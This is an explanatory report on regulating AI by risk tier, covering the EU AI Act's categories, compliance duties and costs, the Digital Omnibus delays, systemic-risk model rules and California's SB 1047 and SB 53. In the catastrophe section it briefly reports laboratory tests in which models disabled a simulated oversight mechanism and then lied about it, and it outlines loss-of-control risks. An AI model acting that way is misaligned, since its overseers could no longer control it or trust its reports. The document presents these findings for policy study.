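# Regulating AI by risk tier and the incentives of private firms to avoid catastrophic harm

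## What are risk tiers, and what counts as a catastrophe?

A risk tier is a legal category of AI systems or models with its own duties, which are heavier where the expected harm is greater. The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, uses such tiers. It bans a few practices outright, puts heavy duties on AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and law enforcement, and leaves most of the rest alone. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters, product suggestions and computer games among the many applications that face few or no rules.

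The most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are subject to separate rules that apply regardless of how the models are used. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes a law that regulates systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. California has also written rules for the most powerful models. The case for such rules rests on the beliefs that a model of this kind could contribute to a catastrophe and that the companies building it will not do enough on their own to prevent one.

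### Why grade rules by risk?

Legislators graded rules by risk long before AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. According to the FDA's *Regulatory Controls*, Class I devices face only general controls, Class II devices also face special controls, and makers of Class III devices, such as pacemakers and artificial hips, need the agency's approval before selling them. PolicyRisk's *FDA Medical Device Classifications* puts about 47% of all devices in Class I, which includes bandages. If the FDA demanded clinical evidence for every bandage, it would waste staff time on products that rarely hurt anyone. If it regulated pacemakers as lightly as bandages, it would learn about faults after patients had died from them.

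*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) traces the popularity of risk-based regulation to Britain in the 1990s, where policymakers thought over-regulation was holding industry back and wanted to send scarce inspectors where they could do the most good. The approach spread to food safety, banking and medicine. *Recital 26* of the AI Act, published by the European Commission, gives much the same reason, that rules should fit the intensity and scope of the risks.

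The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (*Article 3*, on the European Commission's site). The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected harm. Suppose one product has a 1-in-100 chance each year of doing $1 million of damage, and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance of doing $1 billion. The expected harm is $10,000 a year in both cases.

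The two products have the same expected harm, but a regulator has reason to treat them differently. Makers and insurers can learn from the record of frequent small losses, but a rare, enormous loss may have no record until it happens, which makes estimating its probability close to guesswork. If the yearly probability for the second product could as easily be 1 in 10 million as 1 in 1,000, its expected harm could be anywhere from $100 to $1 million a year.

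Fry objects to the whole approach, arguing that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainties whose likelihood and impact nobody can calculate. KIT's *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* adds that the word "risk" implies quantities, while the Act also applies it to fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative judgment. These objections weaken any claim that the tiers are precise, but they do less to undermine the use of tiers, because a regulator who cannot calculate risk still has to decide where to send inspectors.

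### General-purpose models, frontier models and open weights

An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to carry out tasks. An AI system is the finished product, which adds features such as a chat window or output filters to the model. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. Large language models are the usual example. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and its maker is a frontier developer. This year's frontier model will soon be ordinary, so a legal definition has to keep up with the technology.

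Lawmakers have several names for this top group. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cautions that "dual-use foundation models", a term from a 2023 US executive order that has since lapsed, is not a synonym for the AI Act's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". In the Act, systemic risk means large-scale risk that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

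Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, or weights, the internal numbers that determine what it produces. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier developers, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to perform that many. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that lawmakers like this measure because compute tracks capability closely within a given type of model, officials can verify it, and small developers cannot afford enough of it to come under the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

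Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish them. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model; a fully open-source model also comes with its code and information about its training data. Bengio and colleagues say open weights have large benefits for research and commerce, particularly for people with few resources. But a developer cannot recall weights after publishing them, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than on a hosted model.

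### Use, model or company

A tier can attach to a use, to a model or to a company.

Screening job applicants is a typical regulated use. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives automated job-matching and ranking tools as an example of a high-risk system, which the Act allows under heavy duties, and says that AI in recruitment may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. A model tier is based on what the model can do, or on training compute as a stand-in for that. A company tier is based on the company's size or spending. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest as an illustration that a law might cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

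Three kinds of risk tier can apply to the same model. For example, a Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue might train a language model using 3 × 10^26 operations, and a recruitment firm in Lyon might build a tool on it that ranks CVs. The tool would be a high-risk system under the AI Act because of its purpose, once the rules for such uses begin to apply in December 2027. The model would be a frontier model under SB 53 because of its training compute. Because the company's revenue exceeds $500 million, it would also be a "large frontier developer", which must publish a safety framework stating which model capabilities call for which safeguards.

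If the recruitment firm instead uses the model only to tell callers its opening hours, the heavy duties on the use no longer apply, but the developer's duties do not change. If the original use stays the same but a start-up with $20 million in revenue trains the model, the start-up must still publish a basic report on the model at release, but it does not need a framework.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to use-based rules because a business using a model can do little about a danger that arose in training, such as a tendency to deceive. They also think these rules cover too much harmless activity. Under HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, since the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, takes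 a different view of what is practical, arguing that governments already regulate applications at home but would struggle to verify what developers around the world are doing at the frontier. Both views can be right, because the danger may arise where regulators have trouble seeing it.

Model tiers get closer to the source, but training compute is a proxy, and changes in how developers build models can weaken it.

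The argument for company tiers relies on a comparison between drugs and banks. Regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later. A failure inside a bank, however, can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan liken frontier developers to banks. A developer that fails to vet its staff, or lets a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, has created a danger that no test of its models would reveal. The objection is that company tiers can miss a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged this in the findings of SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary.

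### Before the harm or after it

Lawmakers must also decide when the law applies. Some rules apply before any harm occurs and require a firm to test its product, publish a plan or obtain permission. Liability applies after harm, when victims or the state can claim damages, and it influences a firm's earlier conduct only because the firm expects to pay. The FDA's approval of a pacemaker is an example of the first kind of law, and an injured patient's lawsuit is an example of the second. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* analyses the Act as a set of controls that apply before harm and require providers to anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse.

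Rules set in advance require officials to know which precautions are worth taking. Liability leaves that judgment to the firm, which usually knows its product better. But liability works only if a victim can prove what caused the harm and the defendant can pay for it, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no such victim or defendant.

Many proposals combine safety requirements with liability. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required frontier developers to submit safety plans. It would also have let the attorney general seek damages if a developer's failure to take reasonable care led to a disaster. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) instead proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models if they voluntarily obtain certification from private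 bodies overseen by the government. The public would benefit only if the certifiers' checks prevented more harm than the fear of those lawsuits would have.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is, broadly, the risk of mass death or very large damage, but each law defines it differently. SB 53 covers foreseeable and material risks that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. SB 1047 would have set the damage threshold at $500 million. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or injuries and extends to public health, security and fundamental rights. The legal word "catastrophe" therefore covers events of very different sizes, which under SB 53 range from 51 serious injuries to human extinction.

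The Californian definition also limits how the harm comes about. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The legislators also named biological attack, hacking and loss of control as the dangers in their findings. Bengio and colleagues review the evidence on each, but they draw on work published before December 2025, so their review describes models that newer ones have since surpassed.

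In one test relevant to biological weapons, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Producing a pathogen takes more than answering questions well, though, and studies of how much AI helps people with related laboratory tasks gave mixed results.

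In one cybersecurity competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a cyber intrusion. However, Bengio and colleagues found no report of a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish without people.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control. They also reported that the length of task an AI agent could complete on its own had doubled about every seven months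 since 2019, so this judgment could soon be out of date.

Experts disagree about how likely these harms are. On biological weapons, they disagree mainly about how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work would still hold back a novice with good advice. In cybersecurity, it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more, since both can use the same tool to find flaws. Experts disagree most about loss of control. Some researchers consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

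These probabilities depend partly on what developers spend on testing, security and safeguards, and on whether they hold back a model that fails its tests. A company that expected to bear the whole cost of a disaster would have its own reasons to take these precautions, but Bengio and colleagues argue that AI developers currently bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create. Whether the top tier is needed depends partly on whether firms already have enough reason to prevent a catastrophe.

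## How do the EU's risk categories work?

Most of the AI Act deals with harms much smaller than a catastrophe, such as a person losing a job, a loan or a university place because of a faulty program. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament briefing, Parliament and the Council (the ministers of the member states) added the chapter on general-purpose models later, when they negotiated the text. The older part of the law sorts uses of AI into banned practices, high-risk systems, systems with disclosure duties, and all other uses, which are largely unregulated.

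### Banned practices

The European Commission counts nine banned practices. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely
- social scoring, where a rating of someone's behaviour or character leads to unjustified or unrelated disadvantages
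- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of their traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education
- using biometric data, such as faces, to deduce someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places

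The ninth ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that these bans carry many conditions. Police may still use live facial recognition to look for abducted or missing people, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, though in an emergency the police can start first and ask within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results.

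A ban therefore usually covers a technology in a particular setting. An employer may not use software that reads its staff's moods from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop may use the same software on its customers, but the software then counts as high-risk, and the shop must tell them about it.

### What makes a system high-risk

Under *Article 6*, on the European Commission's site, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or what people use it for.

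The product route covers goods regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. AI is high-risk under this route if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. AI that suggests recipes on a connected toaster would not qualify.

The use route relies on Annex III, a list of sensitive purposes in eight areas. *Article 6(1)*, an unofficial guide to the classification rules, lists them as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and insurance, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The annex names particular uses within each area, so software for ordering stationery is not high-risk merely because the police own it.

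Whoever develops a system and sells it under their own name is its provider, and an organisation that uses it in its work is a deployer. Most of the duties fall on the provider.

| Duty | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the system and keep the analysis up to date |
| Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for and correct bias |
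| Technical documentation | Show in writing, before sale, how the system meets the requirements, and keep the file for ten years |
| Logs | Build in automatic recording of events, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months |
| Instructions | Tell deployers the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances that may cause harm |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it |
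| Accuracy and security | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, declare it, and protect the system from attack |
| Quality management | Write down procedures for design, testing and compliance, and state who answers for each |
| Conformity | Assess the system against the requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark |
| Registration | Enter an Annex III system in an EU database (critical infrastructure goes in national registers) |
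| After sale | Monitor the system, report serious incidents, and repair, withdraw or recall it if it breaks the rules |

Many of these duties depend on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", which are too vague for engineers to test software against. The Act therefore relies on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirement. Without them, a provider has to interpret the requirement itself, and the regulator may disagree with its interpretation.

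Deployers have fewer duties than providers. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene, monitor the system and suspend it if it appears dangerous. Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

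### Who checks, and what it costs to break the rules

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, *Article 43* requires the provider to check its own system through "internal control", with no outside body involved. By contrast, the FDA reviews pacemakers before they can be sold.

The exception is biometrics, where a provider may assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt in their place. Otherwise, a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must assess the system. For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, which may also involve a notified body.

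Once a product is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can ask for the provider's documents and logs and have the product taken off the market. The Commission supervises some systems itself, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

The largest fines are for banned practices, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a copy of the relevant article. *Article 99* sets the maximum for breaches of the high-risk and disclosure duties at €15 million or 3% of turnover. The higher figure is the limit for large companies, and the lower is the limit for small and medium-sized ones. A provider with €2 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €60 million for selling a high-risk system without the required checks, and one with €20 million up to €600,000.

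### Disclosure, and everything else

Article 50 covers cases where the main danger is that people do not know they are dealing with AI. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. A deployer that publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one. Most of these duties began on 2 August 2026, but providers of generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output.

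The disclosure duties can apply in addition to the duties for high-risk systems. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers has to meet both. The usual picture of the Act as a pyramid, with each system on one level, is therefore slightly misleading.

Below this tier is a large group of systems that includes spam filters and computer games. One duty still applies to this group, because every provider and deployer must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. This duty was stricter until July 2026, when legislators removed the requirement that companies ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy. Other laws, such as those on data protection and consumer safety, apply in every tier. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes and those developed solely for scientific research.

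### An example: software that ranks job applications

A recruitment firm in Lyon sells a tool that reads CVs. It compares each application with those of people the client has hired and gives the candidate a score from 0 to 100. The client's recruiters see the candidates listed from highest score to lowest.

The Act applies to the tool only if it is an AI system. The definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The Lyon tool meets this definition because it has learned from past hiring what a promising CV looks like, whereas a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience infers nothing and is not covered.

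The next step is to identify the tool's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. This makes it hard for a firm to advertise a tool for finding the best candidates while telling regulators that it does something else. Annex III lists AI for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the tool is high-risk unless an exception applies.

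Article 6(3) contains that exception. A system on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions, and the Act names four situations in which this holds. In recruitment they might look like this:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into one file format.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as polishing the wording of a recruiter's letter.
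- It detects patterns in past decisions, for instance by flagging that a recruiter has become harsher over the year, and does not replace or influence the original judgment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating applications.

Under Article 6, a listed system that "performs profiling of natural persons" is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, where it covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their performance at work. A score that predicts how well an applicant would do a job closely fits that definition. The Lyon firm therefore could not rely on the last condition by arguing that its tool only prepares a list and a human recruiter makes the decision, even if the recruiter reads every CV.

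The override is sensible. A recruiter with one afternoon to review 400 applications will read the top of the list more carefully than the bottom, whatever the instructions recommend, so the score influences the decision even though a human makes it.

Before it sells the tool, the firm must check it for bias and correct any it finds. If a client's earlier hires were mostly men, for example, the tool may have learned to give higher scores to CVs that resemble men's. The Act allows the firm to use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, if it could not find the bias any other way, provided that it protects the data and deletes them afterwards. The firm must also make it possible for recruiters to disregard a score. It then writes the technical file, checks for itself that the tool complies, signs the declaration, attaches a digital CE mark and registers the tool, all without an official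 having to inspect the software before the first client uses it.

The client, as deployer, must put a competent person in charge of the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. A city council would also have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights, and could not use the tool if it was missing from the EU database.

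If the client resells the tool under its own brand, it becomes the provider and takes on all of the provider's duties. A company also becomes a provider if it repurposes a general-purpose chatbot that wasn't classified as high-risk to rank job applicants. A human resources department could do this in an afternoon without realizing that the company's legal role had changed.

A simpler product would face fewer requirements. If the firm sold a program that only removed names and photographs from CVs, it could conclude that this was a narrow procedural task. It would still have to document its reasoning, register the program and show the assessment to any authority that asked.

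### The Digital Omnibus

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties were due to begin.

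The main reason for the delay was that the standards did not exist. In May 2023, the Commission had asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce them by April 2025. According to the European Parliament briefing, they missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Member states had also been slow to set up their authorities. According to the preamble of the Omnibus, these delays made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

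The missing standards affected biometrics providers most. A provider that cannot apply a standard, or a common specification in its place, cannot choose to assess its own system and must use a notified body. Countries were also late in appointing these bodies. Without the postponement, some firms would have been legally required to obtain an assessment that nobody could yet provide.

At the same time, legislators added the ban on AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material. The ban covers apps made for this purpose and general image generators whose makers could foresee such output and failed to install reasonable safeguards. Legislators also narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude AI that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. They moved machinery out of the main regime, so AI in factory machines will come under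 the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation by August 2028.

The exemption for older products may matter more than the new dates. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus explains that this exemption applies to the type and model, so it also covers copies sold later. If the Lyon firm sells one copy of its tool in November 2027, it can still sell the same version in 2029 without doing any of the work described above. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Software firms update their products often, so many products will eventually have to comply, but the exemption gives providers a reason to delay redesigns that might make old products safer.

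Supporters of the postponement can reasonably argue that duties don't protect people if nobody knows how to meet them. But software will rank applicants for 16 more months without the Act's safeguards, and companies that prepared for the original date gained no advantage over those that waited.

### Are the categories in the right places?

The Act defines risk by probability and severity, but legislators assigned types of system to tiers in advance, so nobody has to calculate either to find out which tier a system belongs in. A tool that ranks ten job applicants a year for a bakery is in the same tier as one that ranks a million for a supermarket chain. *Taking AI Risks Seriously* (Novelli et al., 2023) criticised the draft Act for this and proposed judging each system in concrete scenarios, taking account of who is exposed to a hazard and how vulnerable they are. This would match duties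 to dangers more closely than a fixed list does, but a company could not know its duties until it had finished an elaborate study, which a regulator might then dispute. With a fixed list, it can look up its duties in a few minutes.

Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses to the list if they are at least as risky as those already on it, and to remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk. The criteria include how many people a system could harm, whether they can opt out, and how easily someone can reverse the result. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas. A companion chatbot for lonely teenagers falls outside all eight, so if it proved harmful without breaking one of the bans, the EU would need a new law to move it into the high-risk tier.

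The Act also doesn't set a number for how much risk is too much. Providers must reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", and in most cases the provider makes that judgment. Aviation regulators do set a number. For large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure should have a probability of around one in a billion per flight hour. There is also a numerical test that could be applied to the Lyon tool. Since 1978, US federal agencies have used a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's is evidence of discrimination. Suppose that 30% of men and 21% of women reach the shortlist. The women's rate is 0.7 times the men's, so the tool would fail this test. Under the AI Act, one provider could judge the same gap acceptable because the men had more experience, while another could judge it unacceptable and start again.

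The Act requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but lets them choose the metrics and thresholds. The usual defence of leaving numbers out of the Act is that no single threshold could cover surgical robots, exam marking and asylum claims, and that a bad one would allow firms to discriminate up to that limit. This is a good argument against one threshold for the whole Act, but it is less convincing against separate thresholds for separate uses. The missing standards could supply some of these, or at least a common method for choosing them.

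Letting providers check their own products is the most obvious target for criticism. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that providers would mostly assess themselves against standards written by private bodies, where consumer and civil rights groups have little influence. Providers also have a direct interest in finding that their products pass.

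Defenders of self-certification point out that the EU has let makers of many ordinary products certify themselves for decades, with penalties for those who lie. Few people are qualified to audit AI, and sending every CV tool through a handful of notified bodies would create a long queue. Under the Act, the Commission may extend outside assessment to the other seven areas after weighing how well self-checking works and whether the notified bodies have the capacity. How well self-checking works depends on how likely a false declaration is to be discovered. Someone injured by a faulty lift knows about it, but an applicant whom a biased tool ranked 212th out of 400 will probably never find out about the bias. Self-certification is therefore a weaker safeguard for hiring software than for most goods that carry a CE mark.

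### What compliance may cost

Every figure for the cost of the high-risk tier is a forecast, because no firm has yet had to comply. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4% of its price. Verifying compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500.

Those sums leave out the quality management system. The study behind the assessment, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that a company without one would spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The number of products sharing this cost matters more than the average. At a set-up cost of €250,000, a company with 20 high-risk AI systems pays €12,500 for each, while a start-up with one pays the whole amount.

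Mueller, of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally critical of technology regulation, drew on the same study in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). Mueller estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and a small business with one high-risk system up to €400,000. Laurer, Renda and Yeung, three of the CEPS researchers, replied that this misread their work. They wrote that the larger estimates assumed firms met none of the requirements already, whereas a competent developer tests and documents its software anyway. They also objected to applying costs that fall only on high-risk systems to all spending on AI.

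The reply is more convincing about the €31 billion figure than about the worry over small firms. Legislators evidently shared that worry, since the Omnibus extends a simplified form of quality management from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. It also lets these companies, and somewhat larger ones, use a shorter form for the technical documentation. Both changes lower the fixed cost, though nobody can know by how much until the duties begin.

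### How often the borders are unclear

A company has to know its AI system's tier before it can estimate any of these costs. In a 2023 study, appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under the draft Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, but it could not tell for the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been from 18% to 58%. In its impact assessment, the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of all AI applications to be high-risk.

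The study's figures are weak evidence about AI in general, because the researchers selected the systems rather than drawing them at random. They also worked from a draft, before legislators settled the exception in Article 6(3). That exception probably moved some of the doubtful cases out of the high-risk tier, but it introduced new phrases that are open to dispute, such as "narrow procedural task". For example, a program that highlights the passages in a CV that match a job advertisement could be seen as evaluating the applicant or only the document. Which reading applies determines whether its maker faces the full list of duties or only has to make a short entry in a database.

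In 2023, more than a hundred civil society groups objected that the exception also lets providers decide whether the strict rules apply to them. The registration duty partly addresses this, because a firm that exempts itself must leave a record that journalists and regulators can check for implausible cases. But the register is not public for law enforcement and migration, and the duty does not address firms that never register.

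The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) appeared in May, with sections on the role of human involvement and on AI that forms part of a larger system. Examples will settle many ordinary cases, but not all of them. Because the law classifies a listed use as either high-risk or not, a small difference in interpretation can greatly change which duties apply.

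### Other countries

South Korea adopted a milder version of the European approach. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has a tier of "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, but no list of banned uses. The maximum fine is 30 million won (around $20,000), and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any. Companies can ask the science ministry whether their system is high-impact, which is a sensible way to deal with unclear boundaries between categories if the ministry can keep up with the questions. In the EU, providers classify their own systems, and the authorities may later disagree.

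Colorado passed the first broad American law of this type in May 2024. It covered AI that plays a substantial part in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing and loans, and required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The governor signed it with open reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They could not agree on changes, so in August 2025 they postponed the start from February to June 2026 to allow time for another attempt.

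Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated "high-impact" systems. The bill left the definition of that term to later regulations, and critics complained that Parliament was voting on an undefined category. The government later proposed a list of uses that would count as high-impact. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament, and the minister who took charge of AI that year said he would not bring it back in the same form.

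The United Kingdom chose to rely on existing regulators rather than create risk tiers. In a 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, and asked each regulator to apply them in its own field. A tool that ranks job applicants therefore has no AI risk category in the UK, but it must still comply with equality and data protection law. In 2024, the data protection regulator audited several providers of AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations, using powers that predate AI legislation. The weakness of this approach is that each regulator can act only within its own field, while a general-purpose model spans every field and no single regulator is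 responsible for it.

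## Which general-purpose models get the strictest rules?

The EU's high-risk duties depend on a system's intended purpose. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) explains that even the accuracy a system must reach varies with that purpose. A large language model has no particular purpose. One customer uses it to rank job applications, another to write birthday poems, and a third may ask it how to grow a dangerous virus. Its developer cannot write a separate risk analysis for every use.

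Regulating only the customers would not be enough either, because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out, customers can do little about a danger that arose in training. The recruitment firm in Lyon has no reason even to check whether the model its tool is built on would help someone make a pathogen. A model that the developer uses only internally has no customers to regulate.

In November 2023, during the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving general-purpose models to codes of conduct, while Parliament wanted binding rules. The compromise set a few light duties for all such models and created a stricter tier for those with systemic risk.

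### The EU's test

The light duties are to write technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

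Under Article 51, a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will.

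The developer may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model with outdated methods, and the model scores far below the leading models on every test. The company has a reasonable case, but the Commission decides, and the heavier duties apply if it rejects the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

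### What the systemic-risk tier requires

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of these models. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

These duties are too general for a developer to know which tests to run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter covers only the top tier. Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, decides in advance what level of risk it would accept, and sends the authorities a report on each model before release. The developer must always examine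 four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must normally bring in independent evaluators too.

The code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights.

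Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, arguing that the code went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance by other means. Signing does not give a company the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

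### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law for frontier models, was stricter than the law it has now. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Besides writing safety plans, their developers would have had to build in a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He feared that this would give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened a group of experts, who produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency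 Measure* that he was rebuilding SB 53 around the group's recommendations.

Newsom signed SB 53 that September, although it used the same 10^26 threshold, but this bill imposed lighter duties. A California Assembly analysis notes that it sets no particular safety standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A badly placed threshold does less damage under such a law because developers who cross it mainly have to publish documents.

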